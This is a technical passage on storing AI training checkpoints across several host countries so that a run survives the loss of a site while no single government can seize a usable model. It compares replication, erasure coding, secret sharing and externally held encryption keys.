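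| Sites | Average share to survive the loss of any one | Average share to survive the loss of any two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% (14 TB) | impossible |
| 3 | 67% (9.3 TB) | 100% (14 TB) |
| 4 | 50% (7 TB) | 75% (10.5 TB) |
| 8 | 25% (3.5 TB) | 37.5% (5.3 TB) |

Plain copying gives each host state the whole checkpoint if there are two sites, but only half of it on average if there are four. Half of a model's weights do not make a working model. Adding countries reduces each one's share but also increases the number of governments that might seize a site.

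The bound applies to the average, so the developer can choose where the copies go. It could keep full checkpoints in C and D and none in A and B, which also averages 7 TB per site. That would make sense if it trusted C and D much more than A and B. If it trusted all four about equally, 7 TB at each would be better, because seizing any one site would not yield a complete checkpoint. Plain copies cannot achieve the previous section's minimum of 4.7 TB per site, which requires coded pieces.

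### Where Gemini, TierCheck and PHOENIX keep the spare copy

For years, engineers have designed systems that keep spare copies of checkpoints, though to protect runs against broken machines rather than governments. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023) designed *Gemini*, which is unrelated to Google's models of the same name, to avoid the slowness of remote storage. Saving the training state of MT-NLG, a large language model, took 42 minutes over a 20 Gbit/s connection, and the developers of another, BLOOM, saved only every three hours. Gemini keeps each machine's shard in that machine's own host memory and a second copy in the host memory of another machine, with remote storage as a fallback. It sends the second copy in small chunks during gaps in the training traffic, which let it save after every step in tests without slowing training.

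Gemini usually divides the machines into groups, each with as many machines as there are copies of a shard. With two copies, machines 1 and 2 exchange shards, as do machines 3 and 4. The alternative is a ring, in which each machine sends its copy to the next. If two of four machines fail at once, the pairs lose data in two of the six possible combinations and the ring in four. With 16 machines in pairs, the run can recover from memory in 93.3 percent of double failures.

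The rule assigns copies by machine number, regardless of country. If all of A's machines are numbered before B's, nearly every pair is inside one site. The spare copy then adds nothing to what the site already holds, but it is lost if the site is lost. For a copy to survive the loss of a site, the developer would have to apply the same rule to whole sites. In the four-country example, each site would then hold its own quarter of the training state and one other quarter, 7 TB in all. Pairs and a ring would give different results only if host states seized two sites and pooled what they found.

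| Sites seized | Pairs (A with B, C with D) | Ring (A to B to C to D to A) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | half | half |
| A and B, or C and D | half | three quarters |
| A and D, or B and C | everything | three quarters |
| A and C, or B and D | everything | everything |

The paired layout survives more double failures than the ring, but it also gives more pairs of governments a complete copy (four of the six instead of two). This is because the run survives the loss of C and D exactly when A and B can rebuild the state between them. With plain copies, a developer cannot improve protection against double failures without worsening protection against two governments combining their shards, or vice versa.

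*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stores a spare copy of each machine's checkpoint data in the memory of a neighbour in the same rack, because single machines fail much more often than whole racks and traffic between racks would slow frequent copying. A slower remote store holds copies in case a whole rack fails. In a four-country run, the spare copies would therefore stay in the country where they were made, and the location of the remote store would determine which host state could seize a lasting checkpoint. The tests used only 16 GPUs in four machines, so they are not evidence about storage across borders.

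*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) may send the spare copy much farther. It assumes that a run has several replicas of the model but divides the optimizer values among them. After a crash, a replacement machine can fetch the weights from another replica, but no other machine has the lost optimizer values. So PHOENIX copies each GPU's full state to its own machine's host memory at every step, and sends only the optimizer values to a second machine, which has the same position in another replica. In tests on up to 512 GPUs, this caused no measurable slowdown, and the system replaced a failed machine in about 40 seconds.

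If the replicas were in different countries, the second machine could be abroad. In the intermediate arrangement from the first section, storing another site's 3 TB of optimizer values would raise each site's holding from 5 TB to 8 TB. But each site would have to send 3 TB every 20 seconds, which requires 1,200 Gbit/s. A developer would more likely run several replicas at each site and exchange the values within the site.

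PHOENIX can also spread the copies over different racks or network switches, so that one fault does not destroy both. For 128 shards over 100,000 steps, with each rack having a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at any step, Xie and colleagues estimate 0.128 expected unrecoverable losses with one spare copy and about 0.00001 with two. An engineer could use the same option to separate copies by site. The run would then survive the loss of a site, but each host state would have access to another site's shards.

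Gemini, TierCheck and PHOENIX all hold their spare copies in host memory, so a power-off seizure yields none of them.

### Base checkpoints and differences

TierCheck saves a complete checkpoint, called the base, at intervals such as every 100 steps. Between bases it saves differences, which are compressed gradients. For large tensors it keeps only the largest entries of the gradient, about 1 percent of them, and stores each as a 2-byte value with a 4-byte position. In the example, this is 10 billion entries of 6 bytes, or 60 GB per step, compared with 14 TB for a base.

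After a failure, the software loads the base and applies the stored gradients in order using the Adam formulas. The result is close to the lost state but not bit-for-bit identical. The gradients describe only how the weights should move, so they are of little use without the starting weights and running averages. A developer could therefore store the gradients at every site but keep the bases only in the country it trusts most. A site elsewhere that lost the contents of its memory would then have to fetch a base from that country before it could resume.

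Differences are more dangerous if the host state already has a base, such as an old checkpoint that someone forgot to delete, because it could use an unbroken series of differences to bring that base nearly up to date. A long series is unlikely to exist, because a month of differences would take up nearly 8 petabytes and TierCheck deletes them regularly. Machines keep every base and difference in memory until every machine's part of a new base has reached the remote store. The coordinator then signals all machines to delete the older ones. If the remote store is abroad and the link to it fails, the deletions stop, and recovery data builds up at the site during the kind of crisis in which a seizure is most likely.

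### Recovering without a stored checkpoint

A training run can recover from some failures without a stored checkpoint, because those failures leave GPU memory intact. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) describes AccelPact, software that handles network faults between training steps. Such a fault breaks the connections between GPUs but preserves the weights and optimizer values stored on them. AccelPact rebuilds the connections in under a second, whereas restarting from a checkpoint five steps old would have meant repeating 18 minutes of training on the 16 GPUs tested. But it does not repair a fault in the middle of a step, and recovering from a machine crash still requires a stored copy. A run using AccelPact can save less often, so the newest checkpoint on its drives may be older, but it still has to store checkpoint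 shards.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, go further and do without stored checkpoints even when part of the model is gone. They study runs that divide the layers among groups of machines, called stages, as the split layout divides them among countries. They ignore cases in which another replica still has the missing layers, because the run can simply copy them. When a whole stage disappears, their method, CheckFree, fills it with a weighted average of the stages before and after it:

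Wᵢ = (ωᵢ₋₁·Wᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁·Wᵢ₊₁) / (ωᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁)

Here *Wᵢ* stands for the weights of stage *i*, and ω is the squared length of a stage's latest gradient, so the neighbour whose weights are still changing more has more influence on the result. The software then raises the new stage's learning rate by 10 percent and continues training. The method relies on the observation that neighbouring layers in language models have partly overlapping functions.

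The first and last stages have only one neighbour each. An extended version, CheckFree+, runs half the data through the model with the first two stages swapped and the last two swapped. This trains each neighbour to do the work of the end stage, so a copy of the neighbour's weights can replace the end stage's. The layers that turn words into numbers and back are small, so the software keeps exact copies of them in the adjacent stages.

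Blagoev and colleagues tested models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on one machine with eight GPUs and simulated the delays between distant locations. Each stage had a 5, 10 or 16 percent chance of failing in any hour. At 5 and 10 percent, models reached a given quality sooner with their methods than with ordinary checkpoints, and up to 12 percent sooner than with a system in which each machine also performs its neighbour's calculations.

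These results are encouraging for cheap training on rented machines without reliable storage, the method's purpose, but they don't carry over well to the four-country run. Losing site B would mean replacing 250 billion trained parameters with an average, and losing two adjacent sites would leave nothing to average. Repairing such damage could take a great deal of computing, whereas 3.5 TB of storage abroad is cheap. Without stored checkpoints, the run also couldn't return to an earlier state after a sudden rise in the model's error. *DataStates-LLM* calls doing so, and adjusting the run, the most viable remedy.

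### Copies that escape the policy

A rule that each site may store only its own quarter of the checkpoint covers the files developers think of as checkpoints. But saving, archiving and testing create other copies, and any of these can leave more of the checkpoint at a site than the rule allows.

**Staging buffers.** PyTorch and ByteCheckpoint both keep checkpoint copies in host memory until a background save finishes. If site A sends its 3.5 TB abroad over a 5 Gbit/s link, those copies may stay in memory there for an hour and a half. Memory can also hold copies of more than one checkpoint at once. Chen and Zhu saved a 1.2-billion-parameter model after every step with PyTorch's tool, and in the fastest background mode host memory use rose from 9 to 32.5 GiB. Judging by the amount written per hour, each checkpoint was about 7.3 GB, so the added memory was enough for three. A power cut erases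 these buffers unless the developer has set them up on a local drive.

**Old checkpoints.** ByteDance keeps every checkpoint so that it can trace how a model developed. Its storage system moves older files from fast solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks but still lists them under the same folder names. If the example run kept every checkpoint, saving every 33 minutes for 90 days would produce about 3,900 checkpoints totaling 54 petabytes, which would fit in a store as big as ByteDance's. Suppose the developer kept full copies at every site for the first 80 days, then began storing only a quarter of each new checkpoint at each site. Unless it also found and erased the earlier files, each host state could still seize a complete checkpoint from 89 percent of the way through training. Ordinary deletion may not be enough, since data can remain on a drive until something overwrites it.

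**Weights for evaluation.** Developers test a model repeatedly during training, and each test needs the complete weights. Of the nearly 35,000 reshardings that Wan and colleagues counted, 19,844 were for evaluation and 13,080 were for moving a model to another stage of training, usually on fewer GPUs. ByteDance used to run a separate job for each resharding, which downloaded the shards, divided them differently and stored the result as an additional checkpoint. Newer software divides the shards again as it loads them, which leaves fewer extra files. But an engineer who shares a model for testing may still use a PyTorch function that merges a folder of shards into one file containing every weight.

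In the example, the complete weights take 2 TB. If the evaluation machines are in country A, the government of A can obtain the whole model there, even though the site in A stores only a quarter of the checkpoint. The developer could restrict evaluation to a site where it is willing to keep a full copy. It could also split the model across the sites during evaluation, but then the intermediate results for every word the model generates would have to cross several borders, which would make the tests much slower.

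## Erasure coding and secret sharing

With plain copies, a run that must survive the loss of any one of its four sites stores an average of 7 TB in each country, or half of the training state. An erasure code lowers this to 4.67 TB because its spare data is calculated from several parts of the state together, instead of being a second copy of each part. In a *k*-of-*n* code, software turns the data into *n* coded pieces, each 1/*k* the size of the original, and any *k* of them are enough to rebuild it. Storage engineers use these codes to protect data against disk failures, and the usual kinds do nothing to keep the data secret. A related method, secret sharing, also hides the data from anyone who has too few pieces.

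### How a code replaces lost data

*ECRM* (Liu, Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) explains the idea with three values and their sum. Suppose three disks hold the numbers 7, 4 and 9, and a fourth holds their sum, 20. If the disk with the 4 fails, the software works out 20 − 7 − 9 = 4. If the disk with the 20 fails, the software adds the other three numbers again. Any three disks are enough to recover all four numbers, so this is a 3-of-4 code. Engineers call the sum a parity. Storing it takes one extra disk, whereas a second copy of each number would take three.

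For files, the software usually combines bits using exclusive or (XOR) instead of adding whole numbers. Each parity bit is 1 if an odd number of the data bits in the same position are 1, and 0 otherwise. The parity is exactly as long as one data piece, and the software can recover a missing piece bit for bit.

A single sum cannot replace two lost numbers. Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published a general solution in 1960, and Krawczyk (1994), in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, outlines one way to use it. The software treats *k* numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at *n* different points. With *k* = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. For the numbers 5 and 3, the line is 5 + 3*x*, and four sites would store these values:

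| Site | A (*x* = 1) | B (*x* = 2) | C (*x* = 3) | D (*x* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

If A and C drop out, B and D still hold two points on the line, 11 at *x* = 2 and 17 at *x* = 4. The line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3 and its value at zero is 11 − 6 = 5. Any two sites are enough, because any two points determine a line. Similarly, any *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real codes use a form of arithmetic in which every result stays within a fixed range, so the pieces don't grow.

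None of the four values in the table is an original number, but most storage systems use a systematic code, in which the first *k* pieces are the original data and only the others are parities. The line for 5 and 3 would then pass through 5 at A and 3 at B, which puts 1 at C and −1 at D. This lets the software read the data directly and calculate only when a piece is missing.

### From recommendation models to checkpoints

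Liu and colleagues used sums to protect recommendation models, which online services use to choose what to show each user. Most of such a model is an enormous table that holds a short list of numbers for each feature of a user or item. The table is spread over the memory of several servers. Liu and colleagues store one sum, called a parity, for each group of *k* entries from different servers. This takes 50 percent more memory for groups of two, 25 percent for groups of four and 10 percent for groups of ten. They spread the parities across the servers, as RAID 5 storage does across disks, so that no single server handles all the parity updates.

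The parity must change whenever one of its entries changes. The software can't update it using the sum of the gradients, because optimizers such as Adam give each parameter its own step size. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4 and squared-gradient averages of 9 and 16. Dividing each gradient by the square root of its average gives two steps of 1, which add up to 2. Dividing the sum of the gradients by the square root of the sum of the averages gives 7/√25, or 1.4. In ECRM, each server therefore updates its own entries and then sends the difference between the new and old values to the server that holds the parity.

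On an 880 GB model, saving a checkpoint every half hour lengthened training by 33.4 percent, compared with about 4 percent for ECRM. *Efficient Fault Tolerance for Recommendation Model Training via Erasure Coding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller gains for a revised version, which reduced the overhead by up to 66 percent instead of 88. Neither version codes the small neural network that completes the model, because the network is easy to copy and keeping it coded would take a lot of work. In one standard benchmark model, the tables make up 99 percent of the parameters but only 35 percent of the gradient traffic, since each batch of data changes few table entries but every weight in the neural network.

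A language model is almost entirely neural network in this sense. To keep a parity current after every step, each site in the example would have to send 3.5 TB every 20 seconds, which requires 1,400 Gbit/s. Coding only the checkpoint saved every 100 steps requires 14 Gbit/s.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ECCHECK*, take this second approach for machines on a fast local network. A save goes as follows:

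1. Each GPU copies its state to host memory, as in ByteCheckpoint.
2. The servers' central processors encode the copies with a Reed-Solomon code built from XOR operations.
3. The machines exchange the results during gaps in the training traffic, until *k* machines hold original data and the other *m* hold parities.
4. At longer intervals, the system also writes a checkpoint to remote storage.

The main tests used a 2-of-4 code on four machines with four GPUs each, and versions of the language models GPT-2, BERT and T5 with 1.6, 5.3 and 20 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues compared the code with their own reconstruction of Gemini, the system described earlier that keeps copies in pairs of machines. Both used the same amount of memory. Coded saves took about 1.6 times as long, but the code could recover from any two failures, while the pairs could recover from only some. Compared with remote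 storage over a 5 Gbit/s connection, coded saves were up to 5.2 times faster and recovery up to 13.9 times faster.

The gain in reliability is substantial in a large cluster. If 2,000 machines are split into 500 groups of four, and each machine has a 1 percent chance of failing before the run can recover, the formulas of Qi and colleagues give the whole checkpoint a 90.5 percent chance of surviving with copies in pairs and a 99.8 percent chance with the code.

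Like Gemini's copies, the coded pieces are lost if the power is cut. The checkpoint in remote storage remains, and the developer would have to code or encrypt it separately. More recent systems also code data in memory. *GhostServe* (2026) protects the working memory of models that answer prompts, and *Leto* (2026) protects GPU memory during training.

### A 3-of-4 code across four countries

The example run could split its checkpoint into three 4.67 TB parts, compute a parity part of the same size, and store one part in each country.

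| Storage method | Per site | In all | Losses it always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, sharded across the sites | 3.5 TB | 14 TB | none |
| 3-of-4 code | 4.67 TB | 18.7 TB | any one site |
| Two plain copies of every shard | 7 TB | 28 TB | any one site |
| 2-of-4 code | 7 TB | 28 TB | any two sites |
| Full copy at every site | 14 TB | 56 TB | any three sites |

The parity can rotate among the sites, as in ECRM, instead of staying in one country. Each site then keeps 3.5 TB of original data, treated as three chunks of 1.17 TB, plus one 1.17 TB parity calculated from one chunk at each of the other three sites. The totals stay the same. This suits the split layout because each site can keep the quarter of the model that it trains and reload it without using the links abroad.

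Erasure coding takes less storage than plain copies but doesn't reduce traffic. Qi and colleagues calculate that the machines exchange *m* times the checkpoint's size at every save, where *m* is the number of parities. With one parity, the four sites would send a total of 14 TB, the same as for a second plain copy. A lockstep run in the replicated layout avoids this traffic because each site already has the whole state and can calculate its own piece. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites' states differ, so one site would have to code its own state and send 14 TB of pieces abroad.

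Rebuilding takes more traffic than copying. If site B loses its drives, it needs 3.5 TB from each of the other three sites, or 10.5 TB in all, to recalculate its quarter of the model. With a plain copy, it would need only 3.5 TB. At 5 Gbit/s, the transfer takes 4.7 hours instead of 1.6, which is a small delay for a loss that may happen once in several years.

### What a captor can read in a coded piece

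A host state can read most of the pieces of a systematic code without breaking it. If the parity is always stored in D, the governments of A, B and C can each read a third of the checkpoint, and D gets only the parity. If the parity rotates among the four countries, each government can read a quarter. Qi and colleagues say that security is outside the scope of their work, and their software tries to minimize traffic when it chooses which machines hold original data. In their four-machine tests, it chose the first and third. If each machine were in a different country, A and C could each read half of the model, even if the developer trusted them least.

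How the software cuts the checkpoint can matter more than the erasure code. The working weights take up 2 TB, and each third of the checkpoint is 4.67 TB. If the software writes the working weights first and cuts the file into three consecutive parts, the first part contains the entire usable model, so a government that seizes it needs nothing from the other countries. The developer can prevent this by coding the weights and the optimizer values separately, so that each of the three data pieces contains only a third of the working weights. ECCheck cuts the checkpoint by GPU, which has the same effect as long as the GPUs at no single site together hold a whole model.

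A parity cannot run as a model by itself, but it still reveals information about the weights. If D's parity for three numbers is 20, its government knows that they are not 7, 4 and 8. Codes that leave no original data in any piece also reveal information. In the straight-line example, the 8 at site A shows that the two numbers add up to 8, which rules out most pairs. Weights tend to cluster around zero, so a captor could narrow the possibilities further. It probably could not recover useful weights this way, but the code does not guarantee that.

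### Secret sharing

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) provides that guarantee with the same kind of polynomial. Krawczyk points out that every coefficient is data in the Reed-Solomon version, while in Shamir's scheme only the constant term is data and the other coefficients are random.

Suppose the secret is 7, the random number is 3 and any two of four sites should be able to recover the secret. The line is 7 + 3*x*, and the software subtracts 11 whenever a result reaches 11 or more. Sites A, B, C and D receive the values at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 2, 5 and 8. B and D can find the slope from their two shares and work back to 7. The government of A has only the share of 10 and learns nothing about the secret from it, even with unlimited computing power. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible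 secrets. Each secret fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so A's share doesn't make any secret more likely than it was before.

For a threshold of three sites, the software adds a second random coefficient, which turns the line into a curve. It repeats the procedure for every number in the checkpoint. Each share is as large as the checkpoint, so the four sites store 14 TB each, or 56 TB in total, the same as with full copies. The software must also generate 28 TB of random numbers for every checkpoint.

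No scheme with the same guarantee can have shares smaller than the secret. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) credits the proof to Karnin and colleagues. Someone with two of the three necessary shares must be unable to rule out any possible secret. The third share then determines which secret is correct, so it must be able to take at least as many values as the secret can.

Krawczyk found a way around this bound by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee, that nobody can learn the secret without breaking a cipher. For a threshold of three sites, his method works as follows:

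1. The software encrypts the 14 TB checkpoint with a new random key.
2. It applies a 3-of-4 erasure code to the encrypted data, which gives four pieces of 4.67 TB.
3. It divides the key into four shares by Shamir's method, also with a threshold of three.
4. It gives each site one piece and one key share, and erases the original key.

Two governments that combined their holdings would have part of an encrypted file and two key shares, from which they could learn nothing about the key. Without the key, even the whole encrypted file would be useless to them. Each share of a 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so each site stores hardly more than with plain coding. In Krawczyk's example of five servers with a threshold of three, his method adds 66 percent to the size of the database, while ordinary secret sharing adds 400 percent. His method relies on a cipher, but that should not trouble a developer who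 already trusts ciphers to protect the model as it moves between sites.

All-or-nothing transforms achieve nearly the same result without separate key shares. Ronald Rivest introduced them in 1997, and Jason Resch and James Plank combined them with Reed-Solomon coding in 2011. The software encrypts the data with a random key, mixes the key with a fingerprint computed from all of the encrypted data, and appends the result. Someone who has everything can recompute the fingerprint, extract the key and decrypt, but someone who lacks a piece cannot. The developer doesn't have to distribute key shares, but it also loses the option of storing them apart from the data.

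| Method, with a threshold of three sites | Per site | What one government learns | What two governments learn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-4 systematic code, fixed parity | 4.67 TB | a third of the state, or a parity | up to two thirds |
| Shamir's secret sharing | 14 TB | nothing | nothing |
| Krawczyk's method | 4.67 TB and 32 bytes | nothing, unless it breaks the cipher | nothing, unless they break the cipher |
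| All-or-nothing transform, then a 3-of-4 code | 4.67 TB and a few bytes | nothing, unless it breaks the cipher | nothing, unless they break the cipher |

A host state could also return an altered share to spoil a recovery. Krawczyk proposed a version of secret sharing that still works when some participants do this. In *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, Bellare and Rogaway (2007) showed that this version may be insecure, depending on the encryption method. A developer who wants protection against altered shares should therefore use a later design.

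Secret sharing adds so little overhead to plain erasure coding that a developer has no good reason to store unprotected pieces. But it protects only stored data. In the replicated layout, every site still has the whole model in memory during training.

### The link between survival and capture

Secret sharing hides the checkpoint from governments that have too few pieces, but some group of governments always has enough. Suppose a run has *S* sites, its stored state must survive the loss of any *f* of them, and recovery uses only what the sites store. Then any *S* − *f* sites together hold enough to recover that state.

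1. Choose any *f* sites and suppose the run loses them. The other *S* − *f* sites must be able to rebuild the training state.
2. Rebuilding is a calculation, and its only inputs are the files at those *S* − *f* sites.
3. The host states of those sites can seize the same files and do the same calculation.

Any *S* − *f* governments acting together can therefore obtain the training state. The proof does not depend on how the software made the files, so no code, cipher or secret-sharing scheme can avoid the result. If the developer wants any single surviving site to be able to restart the run, *f* is *S* − 1, and any single government can obtain the whole training state by seizing its site.

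Secret sharing gives the best protection that this limit allows. With a threshold of *S* − *f*, the run survives *f* losses, and any group of fewer than *S* − *f* governments learns nothing. Plain copies give less protection. If four sites keep copies in pairs, the run is sure to survive only one loss, yet two governments can often assemble the whole checkpoint. With a threshold scheme that survives one loss, three governments are needed to assemble it.

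| Sites | Losses survived | Governments that can rebuild the state | Smallest piece per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | any 1 | 14 TB |
| 4 | 1 | any 3 | 4.67 TB |
| 4 | 2 | any 2 | 7 TB |
| 4 | 3 | any 1 | 14 TB |
| 8 | 1 | any 7 | 2 TB |
| 8 | 4 | any 4 | 3.5 TB |
| 8 | 7 | any 1 | 14 TB |

If the developer stores checkpoints only at the training sites, it needs at least three sites to survive the loss of one and also withstand the seizure of one. With two sites, if either can restart the run, either government can read the checkpoint. Three sites are the *k* = 2 case of Shamir's observation that 2*k* − 1 pieces with a threshold of *k* survive the loss of *k* − 1 pieces and the exposure of *k* − 1 others.

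A high threshold makes the checkpoint harder to steal but easier to destroy. With a threshold of *k* among *S* sites, any *S* − *k* + 1 governments that seize their sites leave the developer with too few pieces to rebuild the checkpoint. In the 3-of-4 scheme, two governments could do this, though they could not read the checkpoint themselves. With eight sites and a threshold of seven, seven governments would have to cooperate to read the checkpoint, but two could still stop the developer from rebuilding it, and there are more governments that might try. A threshold in the middle, such as four or five of eight, is probably better unless the developer fears theft much more than the loss of the run.

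The proof also assumes that a separate authority controls each site. If one American company operates all four sites, the US government might obtain every piece with a single order, and the 3-of-4 scheme would then offer no protection against it. If two sites are in the same country, its government can obtain two pieces at once.

The seizures can also happen at different times. Shamir recommends changing the pieces often so that those exposed at different times can't be combined. In Krawczyk's method, each checkpoint has its own key, so a piece saved in March can't be combined with pieces saved in June. But if the sites keep their old pieces, a government that seized its site in March and two that seized theirs in June would each have a piece of the same March checkpoint. Readable pieces from a plain erasure code are a greater danger. Weights usually change little over a few hundred steps,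 so three thirds from slightly different checkpoints might still make a working model.

The assumption that recovery uses only what the sites store no longer holds if a key is kept elsewhere. Suppose the developer encrypts the checkpoint, puts a full copy at every site and leaves the key with a custodian beyond the reach of all four host states. Any one site can then restart the run with the custodian's help, but the four governments together have only encrypted data. The custodian is in effect a fifth storage location, needed for every recovery. If it loses the key or refuses to release it, the developer can't use any of the four copies either.

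## Encrypted checkpoints with keys held abroad

The developer's head office, a specialist company or a group of governments might hold the key to an encrypted checkpoint. Suppose that in the example the key holder is in a fifth country, E, which hosts none of the four sites, and that each site keeps a full encrypted copy.

Holding the keys abroad protects encrypted checkpoints less than it seems to, because a site needs a readable key each time it saves or restores a checkpoint. The protection depends as much on what the site does with that key afterwards as on where the key's custodian is.

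### Two layers of keys

Software usually encrypts large files with AES, a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A 256-bit AES key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A host state that has only the encrypted files will therefore look for the key instead of attacking the cipher.

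The custodian could encrypt the checkpoint itself, but sending 14 TB to country E takes more than six hours over a 5 Gbit/s link. Developers avoid this with two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the checkpoint at the site, and the custodian's key encrypts the data key, which is only 32 bytes long. The custodian keeps its own key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts internally, so the key never has to leave it. One save and one restore in country A would go like this:

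| Step | What happens | Key readable at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Save 1 | Software at the site generates a random data key | Data key |
| Save 2 | The site sends the data key over a protected link to the custodian, whose HSM encrypts it and sends it back | Data key |
| Save 3 | The machines encrypt the 14 TB with the data key and write it to their drives | Data key |
| Save 4 | The software stores the encrypted data key beside the checkpoint and erases the readable one | None |
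| Restore 1 | The site sends the encrypted data key to the custodian | None |
| Restore 2 | The HSM decrypts the data key, and the custodian returns it over a protected link | Data key |
| Restore 3 | The machines use it to decrypt the checkpoint into memory | Data key |
| Restore 4 | The software erases the data key, and training resumes | None, but the training state is readable in memory |

The two layers also help with old checkpoints that someone forgot to delete. If the custodian destroys its key, every checkpoint that depends on it becomes unreadable, wherever the drives are. A custodian that changed its key every week would use 13 keys in a 90-day run, and destroying one would make a week of checkpoints unreadable in all four countries at once.

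### Why "keys abroad" is ambiguous

Although the custodian's key always stays abroad, the data key may be held locally. Many systems keep a readable copy of it there for convenience. *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how this works for virtual drives encrypted through its key management service (KMS). When a customer attaches an encrypted drive to a server, AWS decrypts the drive's data key and keeps it in dedicated hardware, which uses it for all reading and writing. If the customer then disables the outer key, for instance by disconnecting a key manager abroad, the server can still use the drive. Once the drive is detached, the next attempt to attach it fails.

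If the site in A kept its checkpoints on such a drive for the whole run, the custodian could block its key within a minute in a live seizure, but the running machines could still read every checkpoint on the drive. There could be up to 3,900 of them if the run had deleted none. A power cut would then lock them all, because the data key exists only in volatile memory, according to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*.

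A site can also write checkpoints that it cannot read back. This takes public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published number but only the holder of a matching secret can unlock it. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23 and a starting number of 5:

1. The custodian chooses a secret, 6. It calculates 5⁶, which leaves a remainder of 8, and publishes the 8.
2. At each save, the site chooses a new secret, such as 15. It calculates 8¹⁵, which leaves a remainder of 2, and uses the 2 as the data key.
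3. The site calculates 5¹⁵, which leaves a remainder of 19, and stores the 19 beside the checkpoint.
4. After encrypting the checkpoint, the site erases the 15 and the 2.

To restore the checkpoint, the custodian calculates 19⁶, which also leaves a remainder of 2. The results match because both sides have raised 5 to the power of 6 × 15. The site has only the 8 and the 19 left. With numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer could work out the data key from them.

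Existing tools let a site encrypt checkpoints that it cannot later decrypt. *Sealed boxes*, a feature of the widely used encryption library libsodium, destroys the one-time secret right after encryption, so the sender cannot decrypt its own message later. The site could encrypt the checkpoint with a random data key and put only that key in a sealed box. For customers who only need to encrypt, AWS's *generate_data_key_pair* recommends a similar operation that returns a readable public key and an encrypted private key. The customer must ask AWS to decrypt the private key before reading anything back. According to an older version of the AWS documentation, this operation does not work with keys in custom key stores, a category that includes keys held outside AWS. If that restriction still applies, a developer who wants both write-only checkpoints and a key abroad must encrypt the checkpoints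 with its own software.

Write-only saving also lets the site keep saving while the link to country E is down, because it needs only the custodian's public key. The two-layer procedure above, by contrast, requires a response from the custodian for every save with a new data key.

The developer can also choose something in between, as the table shows for a host state that gets no help from the custodian.

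| What the site does with data keys | Checkpoints a running site can read | Checkpoints readable after a power cut | Restoring the newest checkpoint after a minor crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one data key in memory for the whole run | All of those at the site | None | Needs no custodian |
| Uses a new data key for each checkpoint and keeps it until the next save | The newest | None | Needs no custodian |
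| Uses a new data key for each checkpoint and erases it after the save | None | None | Needs the custodian |

Keeping the newest data key at a running site adds risk, even though the site already has a newer training state in memory, because the key is easier to take. A technician can copy a 32-byte key in an instant and decrypt the drives later, whereas the live state is spread over thousands of GPUs. If the site has another way to recover from minor crashes, such as copies in host memory, erasing the data key is safer.

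With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a file using the public key, and according to libsodium's documentation, the recipient of a sealed box cannot verify who sent it. A host state could therefore replace a stored checkpoint with an altered model, and the custodian would help the site load it. To detect this, the site can send the custodian a fingerprint of each checkpoint when it saves, which is a short code calculated from the checkpoint's contents. The custodian then checks the stored file against that fingerprint before a restore.

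### External key services of the large clouds

A developer that rents its sites from a large cloud company can already keep the outer key elsewhere. In November 2022, AWS launched a service for customers whose rules require them to keep keys outside AWS and under their sole control (AWS 2022). Google Cloud has a similar service, and Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* announced one in July 2026. These services protect ordinary business data, but some also cover storage that a training run might use. Google's covers products including Cloud Storage, a managed version of the Lustre file system, and the AI platform Vertex AI.

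AWS's *External key stores* describes a save much like the one above, with an extra layer of encryption. AWS generates the data key and encrypts it with a key of its own. It sends the result to a proxy program that the customer controls, which passes it to the customer's key manager to be encrypted again. The storage service uses the unencrypted data key to encrypt the file and then destroys that key, though some AWS services keep it for a while to use on more files. So the data key starts out inside AWS's systems and may stay in memory there, even though the customer's key never leaves the key manager.

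Because of the double encryption, neither AWS nor the customer can read the data key alone, so a custodian that leaked its key would not by itself expose the checkpoints. But the developer cannot decrypt them outside AWS, even with the external key, and Google Cloud imposes the same condition. If a dispute cut the developer off from the cloud company's key service, it could not read copies in other countries that depend on that service, and so could not use them to resume the run after losing a site. A developer can avoid this by encrypting the checkpoint in its own software before uploading it to the cloud.

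AWS warns that for most customers, the added risk to availability and speed from holding keys externally will outweigh the perceived security benefits. It recommends a round trip of at most 35 milliseconds between its service and the key manager. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the key manager can be no more than about 3,500 kilometres away, and less in practice. For a site in the Gulf, this recommendation rules out a key manager in the United States or most of western Europe. Google Cloud also advises customers to choose a location near the key manager, because slow responses cause errors.

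The delay matters for checkpoints only if there are many requests. With one data key per checkpoint, the example run would need one key request every 33 minutes. If each of a checkpoint's 10,000 shards had its own data key, a save would need 10,000 requests, which would take nearly six minutes if sent one after another at 35 milliseconds each. Sending them in parallel would shorten this to seconds if the HSM could handle the load. An engineer could also reduce the number of requests by letting the site reuse a data key for many files, but readable keys could then remain at the site.

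### Protecting stored keys against quantum computers

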